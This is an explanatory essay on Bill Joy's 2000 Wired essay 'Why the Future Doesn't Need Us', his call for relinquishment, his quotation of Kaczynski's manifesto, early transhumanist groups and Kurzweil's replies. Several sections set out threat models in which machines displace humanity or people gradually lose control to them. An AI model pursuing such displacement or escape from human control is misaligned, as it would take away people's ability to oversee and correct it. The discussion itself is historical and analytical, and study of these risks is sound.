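# Bill Joy's Call for Relinquishment and the Fear of Being Linked to Anti-Technology Extremism

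## Joy, Kaczynski and the groups that answered the essay

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is an essay by the American computer engineer Bill Joy, published as the cover story of Wired magazine's April 2000 issue. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology (the building of materials and machines atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included artificial intelligence, might cause human extinction. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant stopping development of the technologies that are too dangerous. He also quoted, with partial approval, the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who was serving a life sentence for killing three people with bombs. Over the next two decades, people in the small field that grew up around the dangers of AI seldom asked anyone to stop building it. One possible reason is that they remembered how one of the best-known early warnings about intelligent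 machines had become associated with the most notorious opponent of technology in the United States.

### A warning from inside the industry

Joy was forty-five when the essay appeared. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had worked on the university's version of the Unix operating system and written vi, a text editor that programmers still use. In 1982 he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. As its chief scientist, he contributed to the programming language Java and to Jini, a system for linking appliances and other devices over the internet. He had also advised the White House. Karin (2000), who ran a national supercomputing partnership and disagreed with most of the essay, introduced him as co-chair of the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee.

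These credentials made the essay news before the magazine went on sale. Markoff (2000) observed in the New York Times that warnings about unbridled progress were old but had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy had published a generally cheerful cover article on digital technology in Fortune that same month, and he told Markoff that it dealt with the short term, while the Wired essay dealt with forces that would be harder to control. In the Washington Post, Joel Garreau (2000) stressed that the prediction came from a man who had "invented much of" the technology, and quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand as saying of Joy's temperament, "He is the adult in the room." Virginia Postrel called the essay childish in *Joy, to the World*, but she too acknowledged Joy's standing, describing him as "a techno-celebrity of the first order".

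Trei (2000), an engineer at a security company, wrote in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* that Joy was "not a nut" and had "reputation capital to burn". The second phrase implies that Joy would lose some credibility by saying what he did. He had enough to withstand the loss, but younger and less established people who shared his worry might not have.

The essay also came out at the peak of a boom. The Nasdaq share index, heavy with technology companies, peaked on Friday 10 March 2000, and the April issue of Wired went on sale the following Monday. Reuters described the article as a "rare cry of caution" in an industry that was benefiting from the "new economy". Outside the industry the mood was more mixed. Campaigners were protesting against genetically modified crops, which gave technologists an example of what a popular movement against a technology might look like. The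 word "Frankenfoods" was familiar enough for Karin to use it without explanation.

In 1999, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, presented general readers with the idea of machines that outthink people. Both men thought machines could match human intelligence by 2050. Joy's alarm went back to a conversation with Kurzweil in a bar. He was surprised that serious scientists considered such machines likely, and more disturbed that few of the other acquaintances he asked were worried about them.

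### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski was born in Chicago in 1942 and entered Harvard at sixteen. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan and taught at Berkeley until 1969, when he resigned without explanation. From 1971 he lived near Lincoln, Montana, in a cabin without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted sixteen bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The FBI named the case UNABOM, for "University and Airline Bombing", and reporters turned that into "Unabomber".

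Some of the victims worked in or near Joy's own field. Two of the bombs injured people at Berkeley, in 1982 and 1985. On 24 June 1993 David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, opened a parcel bomb from Kaczynski that nearly killed him and permanently damaged his right hand and right eye. Joy knew Gelernter's work well and said that Linda, a system Gelernter had helped design for coordinating parallel programs, inspired many elements of Jini. Gelernter had written that computing needed a human element, and after the attack some journalists suggested that his views resembled the bomber's. Any critic of computing could face the same comparison, since journalists had applied it even to one of Kaczynski's victims.

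In 1995 Kaczynski wrote to the New York Times and promised to give up terrorism if that paper or the Washington Post printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The manifesto, about 35,000 words long, calls for a revolution against industrial technology. The FBI and the attorney general, Janet Reno, urged publication. It came out that September on the understanding, according to ABA Journal's *April 3, 1996*, that the attacks would cease. David Kaczynski recognised his brother's prose and went to the FBI, which arrested Ted Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received several life sentences and died in prison in 2023.

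Kaczynski had used bombs to get his argument published, so anyone who seriously discussed it afterwards could seem to be giving in to his threat. This made the argument harder to discuss than an unpopular idea normally is.

### What "Luddite" means

Time's chronology of the case, *The Unabomber* (2013), captions a photograph of Kaczynski "domestic terrorist, luddite, and mathematics teacher". The original Luddites were English workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1817. They objected to what particular machines were doing to their trades, and had no general theory of technology. Later usage kept the association with machine-breaking but not the economic grievance, and the word is now usually an insult for someone who fears or dislikes technology in general.

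In Joy's time, people could apply the term "neo-Luddite" loosely enough to include someone who wanted limits on one branch of medicine. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, written in about 2003 by Extropy Institute, an organisation that promoted human enhancement, includes a question about how the Institute responds to "the neo-Luddites, including the President's Council on Bioethics". The council, chaired by the ethicist Leon Kass, advised George W. Bush, and its best-known members worried about cloning and genetic enhancement.

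Some critics of technology have tried to reclaim the word "Luddite". In 1990 Chellis Glendinning published "Notes towards a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", which proposed dismantling nuclear technologies, chemical technologies and genetic engineering, among others, and looking for new technologies on a local scale. Her programme was radical, but the people writers usually count as neo-Luddites are overwhelmingly peaceful. They include Amish and Quaker communities, environmentalists, authors such as Wendell Berry, and parents who keep smartphones from their children. A "Second Luddite Congress" met in a Quaker meeting hall in Barnesville, Ohio, on 13 April 1996, ten days after Kaczynski's arrest. The writer Kirkpatrick Sale drafted much of its manifesto, which defined neo-Luddites as people who reject violence.

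Kaczynski is not the only opponent of technology to have used violence. In 2011 a group in Mexico bombed a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology and issued a manifesto against nanotechnology and computer science. Such attacks are rare, but they shape what people understand by "neo-Luddite" more than peaceful gatherings such as Quaker meetings do, and many critics of technology have rejected the label. The media critic Neil Postman, who appears on most lists of neo-Luddites, said he was not one, and Markoff reported that Joy said the same of himself.

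### Three institutes and one circle of people

Much of the organised response to Joy came from transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human life and abilities. Three American organisations are relevant here, and they had many associates in common.

The Extropy Institute grew out of a magazine. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988, printing 50 copies. They used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. More's *Extropy Institute* (1997) dates the Institute to 1992, but the Institute's closing letter, *Next Steps* (2006), gives 1990. The Institute ran five conferences, but its email list, which began in 1991, probably had more influence. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*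 (2005), many people in the mid-1990s first met transhumanist ideas on the list.

In *The Extropian Creed*, written six months after Joy's essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) reported that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government and meant to push every kind of technology ahead as fast as possible. This made them a very unreceptive audience for a proposal that governments should forbid a line of research. Goertzel liked several Extropians but distrusted their creed. He repeated Moravec's 1993 remark to an interviewer that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He allowed that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but thought the detachment dangerous. Max More, however, wrote of a benevolent future and later softened the creed's libertarian element.

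Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology and to work towards its safe use. That year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of how machines might assemble products molecule by molecule. He thought that the technology could cure most diseases and could also fill arsenals very quickly. Foresight's founders had therefore been thinking about the hazards of one of Joy's three technologies for fourteen years before he wrote, and had chosen to respond by preparing for it.

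The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was the youngest of these groups. Its founders used "Singularity" to mean the point at which machines become more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had set out a plan for reaching that point in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which called for an institution to carry it out. He posted the plan to the Extropians' list on 1 January 2000. On 27 July, about four months after Joy's essay reached newsstands, he founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records the purpose stated in its tax filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes its work on making AI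 systems safer.

The organisation that would do most to spread the fear of uncontrolled AI began as a project to build the technology Joy wanted people to give up. Its founders' view of the danger changed later. According to the same timeline, Yudkowsky came to realise between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality.

The three groups overlapped. Yudkowsky hurried out a new version of his technical design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in time for Foresight's gathering in May 2000. The following spring, Foresight's website carried his notice that the Singularity Institute had obtained its tax exemption. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* introduces him as a "Senior Associate", gives the long-term aim as "to directly implement the Singularity" and includes a reminder of a Singularity session at that weekend's Foresight meeting. Goertzel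 counted Drexler, Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the well-known names behind the Extropian movement. The Extropy Institute's FAQ directed readers curious about the Singularity to Kurzweil's website and to Yudkowsky's institute, and the Extropy Institute announced Kurzweil and Minsky among the keynote speakers for an online summit in 2004.

Not all of these people had adopted a creed. Bostrom recalls that the Extropians' list also drew people who enjoyed the discussion and "were not necessarily joiners", among them the economist Robin Hanson. In 1998, Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the separate World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism academically respectable and to rid it of the "cultishness" that critics saw in its earlier gatherings. Its declaration of principles warns that "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" could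 deprive humanity of great benefits, and in the next sentence that a disaster involving advanced technology could end intelligent life. Both fears were present in the circle from the start, as was concern about how outsiders saw it.

A subscriber posted Garreau's article about the essay to SL4, a new email list on superintelligent AI and related subjects, on the day the Post printed it. In one reply, the head of a small technology company proposed more automation as the solution, including the kind his company was developing.

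Anyone in this milieu who began to suspect that AI research ought to stop would have sounded like Kaczynski's manifesto, both to friends who used "neo-Luddite" as an insult and to a public that had learned the word alongside photographs of a murderer. Yudkowsky was twenty when the essay appeared and did not have a reputation like Joy's to draw on. He or his colleagues might naturally have feared that others would judge the position by its worst-regarded supporters, and kept away from it for that reason. But there are other strong explanations for why they did not campaign for a halt. The founders of the Singularity Institute wanted superhuman AI to exist, and many of their friends would have opposed any government strong enough to prevent it. A person might also have thought a halt desirable but not believed that it could work. The absence of campaigns therefore does not show whether fear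 of being linked to people like Kaczynski shaped what early AI risk thinkers were willing to propose.

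## What Joy meant by relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described a danger common to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortened to GNR. He considered two ways of living with it, defensive shields and escape into space, rejected both, and called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative I see". It would work "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is the contentious part, because the limits would cover research and publication as well as products.

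### From self-replication to relinquishment

According to Joy, the products of all three technologies could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that escapes can keep multiplying until it runs out of whatever it feeds on, so a small mistake can do enormous harm. Joy had worked for most of his career on computer networks, where he knew replication as a nuisance that could disable machines, and he expected it to do much worse in the physical world. His extreme case was "gray goo", nanotechnologists' nickname for replicators that overrun all other life. Drexler had described artificial bacteria that might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, which the Wild Duck Review published the same year, Joy compared such machines to influenza, which nobody has to manufacture once it is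 spreading, and said that a robot that could reproduce would be almost like a wild species.

Joy's next premise was that people would need only knowledge to cause mass destruction with GNR, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building a nuclear weapon, by contrast, took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons generally required large programmes. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said that once personal computers were a million times more powerful, people would be able to make whatever they could design, and "crazy people" would design diseases. During the Cold War, two governments could destroy civilisation. Joy thought it would be difficult, though not inconceivable, to manage a world in which many companies had such power, but he could not imagine managing one in which everybody had it.

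He gave no figures, but an example shows why the number of people with access matters. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The yearly risk is about two in a million with two such people, but about 63 per cent with a million acting independently, even though almost all of them are harmless.

Joy's premise that knowledge alone would suffice is less secure than the arithmetic. Making a pathogen takes more than designing one, and Joy conceded to Walker that geneticists still needed laboratory experiments. He called doing the whole job by computer the "dream of biologists". His premise was therefore a forecast about how far computation would replace laboratory skill.

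Drexler had proposed defending against dangerous replicators with an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines. Joy objected that the shield might itself attack the biosphere, as an immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He compared it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, and quoted Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let only a few per cent of missiles through but that a national umbrella was "nonsense". Joy told Walker that defence has to be perfect, which against viruses means stopping every one, including those nobody has seen before. He wrote that "similar difficulties" applied to shields against robots, but did not describe them.

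Joy also rejected escape into space. Some people proposed colonising the galaxy with probes that copy themselves as they travel. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be nearly everyone, and whether the colonists would take the problem with them. He could also have objected that self-copying probes were an example of the technology he feared.

Joy cited two estimates of humanity's chances of survival to show that carrying on as before was also unacceptable. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both figures are personal judgements, but Joy's argument holds if they are only roughly right, because even a tenth of that risk would be very serious.

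A more damaging objection is that Joy applied a stricter test to shields than to relinquishment. He rejected shields because an imperfect one would fail, yet a ban on a self-replicating technology also fails if a single laboratory ignores it. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who advised the Foresight Institute, made this point in an interview excerpted in the institute's *Merkle to ACM*, saying that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. A defender of Joy could reply that an imperfect ban still lowers the yearly risk by reducing the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, whereas building a shield spreads the knowledge that attackers need. That seems right, but it makes relinquishment a way of lowering the risk, which a good enough shield would also do.

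### Robots as competitors

Artificial intelligence fits Joy's argument badly. He based his account of the robotics danger largely on Moravec's *Robot*, in which the danger does not come from terrorists. Moravec compared it to what happened after the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined North and South America. Within a few thousand years, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, had displaced almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until biological humans could not afford to live. Governments might delay this for a long time by taxing the robots' output and using the money to support people, but Moravec expected the robots to succeed us eventually.

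In that story, firms behave as they ordinarily do, and humans lose because they are the weaker competitors. The passage Joy quoted from Kaczynski's manifesto describes another route to a similar end, a slow drift into dependence on machines. Neither danger requires anyone to misuse technology, so both differ from "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" by a small group.

Joy linked robots to the other two technologies through replication. Once an intelligent robot existed, he thought, it would be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. In Moravec's story, though, the robots win because they are more capable. Machines that did every job better and more cheaply than people would leave humans in much the same position even if they could not reproduce.

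The difference matters for policy. Restricting the technology to a few responsible organisations makes sense if the danger is misuse by individuals, and Joy told Salon that he was not worried about the commercial companies. But keeping those companies' methods secret would not help if the danger is displacement, because the companies themselves would be causing it. Joy does not seem to have settled on one view. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw, which describes the robotics danger much better than his own slogan does.

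At a Stanford forum in the spring of 2000, Moravec argued that machines that displaced people would be a higher form of evolution, and that people should be proud to create them even if the machines wiped humanity out. Joy answered in Salon that societies had long ago stopped leaving such things to natural selection. They pay for a social safety net, for example, although business would be more efficient without one. He concluded that people could also choose not to build their successors. Joy said less about building them safely, and he mentioned Moravec's proposal for laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice" only as part of a "textbook dystopia". His list of alternatives does not include designing reliably benevolent machines, the task Yudkowsky's institute took up that summer.

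Joy based his timetable on hardware. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to run out in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that it could last another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, manufacturers would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a rate of one doubling every eighteen months. This seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by the same date. He had been more cautious a few months earlier, in the October 1999 talk that he expanded into the essay. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy 2000), the text of that talk, gives 2029 for the computers but says only that artificial intelligences exceeding our own might arrive "within the next century". The essay has no new argument about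 software to support the earlier date, and in it Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. By late 2026 AI systems could match or beat skilled people at many kinds of mathematics and programming, though no robot could manufacture its own successors.

### Treaties, inspectors and oaths

Joy's evidence that relinquishment can work comes from weapons policy. The United States had unilaterally given up developing biological weapons, which Joy called a "shining example". As he told it, the government saw that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that terrorists and hostile states could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it did not pursue them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 wrote the same policy into international law. Joy hoped that nuclear disarmament would come next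 and that governments would acquire a "habit" of giving up dangerous technologies. But he also knew that a 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under an international agency had come to nothing, and that the US Senate had recently rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

The Soviet Union's conduct is the main problem for this precedent. It signed the 1972 convention and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. All this was public by 2000, but Joy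 did not mention it.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to catch the Soviet Union's violations. Its members were still negotiating an inspection system when Joy wrote, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Joy said that GNR would need "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", only much larger, but no such regime existed yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, was the better example.

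The American decision to give up biological weapons is a stronger example than the treaty, because a country that gives up a weapon for fear that others will copy it has a reason to do so whatever its rivals do. But the United States gave up fairly little, since it kept its nuclear arsenal and its generals had never valued biological weapons much. A government that gave up AI or genetic engineering would lose medicines, profits and perhaps military strength, so it would have a much stronger motive to cheat and more reason to suspect others of cheating.

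Joy acknowledged that inspection would be difficult, and more so where forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. Atomic tests are conspicuous and instruments can measure radioactivity, but a company's research on a dangerous virus may look like its research on a vaccine. Inspectors would need access to computer networks as well as buildings. Joy expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy and from companies with trade secrets, and he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make the openness tolerable. In Salon, he raised the idea of an unpublished patent, which would let a company profit from work on a virus without revealing how it was done. He immediately acknowledged that the idea sounded like Kafka and that courts would struggle to enforce a secret patent.

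The inspectors would also need help from the people they were inspecting. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations "even at high personal cost". He cited the physicist Hans Bethe, a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* quotes a roughly similar oath that the Institute for Social Invention, a group in London, had already proposed for scientists, engineers and executives. The Soviet case gives mixed evidence on these ideas. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat, had trained as a physician, but medical ethics did not keep him out of weapons work. The West learned more from Pasechnik than it had from years of suspicion, which supports Joy's point about whistleblowers.

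### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

The weapons conventions also bear on how much to give up, which Joy left vague because he never listed what should stop. They prohibit weapons but not virology or industrial chemistry, and the biological convention expressly allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes. Joy's wording often suggested similar limits. He wrote of "certain" GNR technologies, and he approved of golden rice, a crop with genes added to give it vitamin A, provided that its developers took proper care.

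Kurzweil took Joy to mean giving up whole fields. Max More rejected relinquishment in his reply to Joy, but Kurzweil (2000) accepted part of it in *Promise + Peril*, published in Interactive Week that October. He shared Joy's fears and said that he often defended their technical plausibility against sceptics. He disputed the remedy, and sorted the possible remedies by how much technology each would give up. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology. Broad relinquishment would give up a field such as nanotechnology or AI. Fine-grained relinquishment would give up specific dangerous designs or publications while the field went on. Kurzweil wrote that if he and Joy disagreed, it was over "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable".

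He rejected the broad version for several reasons. He argued that nanotechnology results from miniaturisation in every branch of engineering, so there is no central project for a government to close. A ban, he said, would push the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also abandon people with cancer, who are waiting for treatments that depend on the same research. A company or country that stopped the research would commit "economic suicide".

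Like Joy, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski to show how closely the benefits and dangers of technology are bound together. Kaczynski had written that nobody can keep modern medicine without the entire technological system behind it. Kurzweil used this point to argue for keeping the system that Kaczynski wanted to abolish. The quotation is awkward for Kurzweil too, because fine-grained relinquishment assumes that engineers can remove some of the dangerous parts and keep the rest.

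His examples of how they might do so come from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicating machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the operators can stop the copying by withholding them. Living cells cannot work like this because they carry their own DNA, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could in this respect be safer than biotechnology. He also proposed regulation, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

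Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a test case for defence. He estimated that the harm done by viruses was less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, because antivirus software and similar measures had kept up. This is weak evidence about deadlier replicators, because engineers can wipe an infected computer and restore its files, which nobody can do for the victims of an epidemic. Kurzweil admitted that computer viruses are rarely lethal, but argued that this was why society had been relaxed about them, and that it would respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill many people. Even a strong response may come too late if the replicator spreads in days.

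Wired had printed Kurzweil's remark about granularity among its readers' letters that July. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post, reproduces it with a comment by Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had popularised the idea of the Singularity. Vinge liked the term, but added that kinds of relinquishment that need "nonrelinquished enforcement" are "probably bad". He presumably meant bans that the authorities could police only by keeping the forbidden technology for themselves. If it took advanced AI to detect illegal AI research, for instance, a ban would give the inspectors a monopoly on advanced AI. Joy's plan to police cyberspace on an unprecedented scale is more open to this objection than a rule against one known design, which an inspector can recognise without using it.

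### Recombinant DNA and the 1918 flu

Biologists had tried something like fine-grained relinquishment a quarter of a century before Joy wrote. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still barred a few. The US National Institutes of Health issued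 similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

Joy did not use the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example, though it seems closer to what he wanted than the weapons treaties are, because researchers imposed the limits on their own work. It supports Kurzweil's version of relinquishment, since it covered named experiments, lasted less than a year and left the field free to grow into an industry. Conditions were also unusually good, because few laboratories had the skills, most of them depended on public grants, and there was little money to be made yet. Joy's complaint about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was that companies were now racing one another for enormous profits. Berg and his colleagues were also trying to prevent accidents, and a voluntary agreement among biologists would not restrain someone who wanted to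 start an epidemic.

In October 2005, researchers announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Its full genetic sequence was available in a public database. Joy and Kurzweil, worried about deliberate misuse, protested together in the New York Times on 17 October. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their demand for "international agreements by scientific organizations to limit such publications", and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against dangerous viruses. Kurzweil also wanted the sequence taken off the web, according to Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’*.

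Withholding a single genome is about as narrow as relinquishment can be. Joy and Kurzweil would have let influenza research continue, and they wanted governments to spend more on the defensive part of it. But a US government advisory board on biosecurity had already judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks, and the sequence stayed online. Joy had anticipated the difficulty in his essay, where he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely, and "once they are out, they are out". A narrow restriction blocks less research than a broad one, but somebody has to spot the dangerous item before it is published. Scientists, however, wanted the sequence in order to learn why the 1918 strain was so lethal and to test drugs and vaccines against it, so it was useful for the defensive work that Joy and Kurzweil wanted to fund.

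### How far Joy and Kurzweil disagreed

By 2005, Joy and Kurzweil held similar views on biology, mostly because Joy had changed his. Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003) reports that Joy had written two manuscripts of a book to follow the essay and held back the second because he was "not satisfied with the prescriptions". Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quotes the same interview, in which he said his new aim was to "give the good guys a head start". Kurzweil had said something similar in his 2000 letter to Wired, that fine-grained relinquishment would allow time to develop defences.

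Joy's later proposals were also narrower than the essay's. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* describes two that he gave to the New York Times Magazine. Companies doing research that their peers considered risky would have to insure against catastrophe, and guilds of scientists could restrict access to dangerous ideas, such as the genetic code of the plague. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), he presented the insurance scheme as a substitute for some regulation. Actuaries would price the risk, dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the worst of them. By then his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation. He told Huang that society could greatly reduce the danger "without losing much of our ability to innovate", and that he did not expect humanity to become extinct this century.

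Even in 2000, Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the word "relinquishment" suggested. Both took the dangers seriously, wanted technology to advance and thought that some things should not be built. They differed over whether defences could keep up with the dangers. Kurzweil thought they probably could, and saw restrictions as a way to gain time. Joy relied mainly on restrictions because he thought defences could not keep up. He never entirely gave up this view. In 2006, while investing in vaccines and antiviral drugs, he still wondered whether a perfect immune system was impossible in principle, in which case society "had better limit access to some information".

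Kurzweil and Joy had much less to offer on AI. Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment concerned nanotechnology, and the proposals Joy made after the essay were mostly about germs. Researchers can withhold one genome because the danger lies in that genome. But Moravec's story warns of machines that are better than people at nearly everything, and AI research aimed to make machines more capable, so there may be no small part to leave out. If so, anyone who feared displacement would have to ask the whole field, or at least its most ambitious branch, to stop, and Kurzweil had described giving up a field as only "slightly less sweeping" than what Kaczynski wanted.

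## Quoting the Unabomber: the argument and its author

Joy found Kaczynski's argument about intelligent machines in a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Kurzweil, an optimist, gave him in the autumn of 1998. A long quotation about a future run by machines, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", troubled him most. Readers had to turn the page to learn that Kaczynski had written it. Joy began showing friends the quotation in the book and watching how they reacted when they discovered who wrote it. He then did much the same in his Wired essay, quoting the passage near the start and naming Kaczynski only afterwards.

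The words come from paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto. The Washington Post (1995) had printed those paragraphs under the plainer heading "The Future". Kurzweil and Joy held back the author's name at first, so readers judged the reasoning before they could react to the man. The drawback is that a reader who agrees with the passage and then learns that a murderer wrote it may remember its author better than its argument.

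### Dependence without a revolt

Kaczynski supposes that industrial society survives the next several decades and comes to run smoothly. He also supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, so nobody needs to work. In that case, he writes, either the machines make their own decisions or people keep control of them.

Kaczynski says that if machines make the decisions, nobody can guess how they will behave, but humanity will be at their mercy. He expects people to hand over decisions gradually, as society becomes more complex and machines more intelligent, because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running will be too complex for humans to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide", so people would have no practical choice but to accept their decisions.

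If people kept control, Kaczynski expected a "tiny elite" to have it. An ordinary person might still control a car or a home computer, but the elite would control the large systems. It would have better techniques for managing everyone else and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. A kindly elite would keep everybody fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, and would "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought such a life would be purposeless because it would frustrate a need he called the "power process". The political theorist Sean Fleming explains in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024) that this is the need to pursue goals that take effort and to reach a reasonable number of them. Engineers would have to alter people to remove this need, and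 the altered people might then be happy, but only in the way domestic animals are.

Kaczynski says he is not suggesting that machines would seize power or that people would deliberately hand it over. In paragraph 175, which Joy did not print, he also considers what happens if AI research fails. He expects a growing surplus of less able workers, while employers demand ever more training and docility from the rest. Joy also left out paragraph 179, where Kaczynski concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences", so Wired's readers saw the forecast without the revolution he meant it to justify.

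Kaczynski's forecast has gaps. Dependence alone is not a disaster, and Kilty (2000) pointed out in *Bill Joy's Fears* that people had depended on crops and animals for thousands of years. Dependence on machines would be dangerous because they might stop serving people who could no longer do without them. Kaczynski's only reason to expect this is that nobody can predict what the machines would do. He says almost as little about the elite. People whose work nobody needs could still vote, and he mentions only "improved techniques" of control to explain why votes would not protect them.

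Kaczynski's account of how people would lose control is more persuasive, because each step looks sensible to the person taking it. Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries with Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers whose judgement he respected more than anyone's. When asked about Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seems to have meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski also expected people to become dependent on machines through gradual changes that they got used to.

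### Joy's precautions

Joy distanced himself from Kaczynski as soon as he named him. He wrote that he was "no apologist for Kaczynski", whose actions were murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He called Gelernter, one of the victims, "my friend", and said that he himself could easily have been the next target. He then wrote that Kaczynski was "clearly a Luddite", but that saying so did not dismiss his argument. Joy saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", which limited his concession to three paragraphs of the manifesto.

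Joy took other precautions later in the essay. After a long account of his career, he wrote that he trusted it was clear "that I am not a Luddite", and added that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life. He also defended his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had criticised genetically engineered crops, against the same label. In a footnote, he said that the newspapers had published the manifesto "under duress". He agreed with Gelernter, who thought the decision was a hard one but would have advised against publishing.

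Joy told his readers that calling someone a "Luddite" refutes nothing, but he also took trouble to show that the word did not apply to him or his friends. These positions are consistent, because he expected some people to stop listening once they heard the word, whatever its logical force. Apart from leaving Kaczynski out, he had no other way to keep their attention.

### Crimes, truth and credibility

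People who object to the quotation may mean that Kaczynski's crimes discredit the argument, that the crimes make him a poor authority, or that quoting him does harm even if he was right. These objections need separate answers.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because the evidence supports it. Similarly, whether people would become unable to do without machines depends on the people and the machines, not on Kaczynski's bombings.

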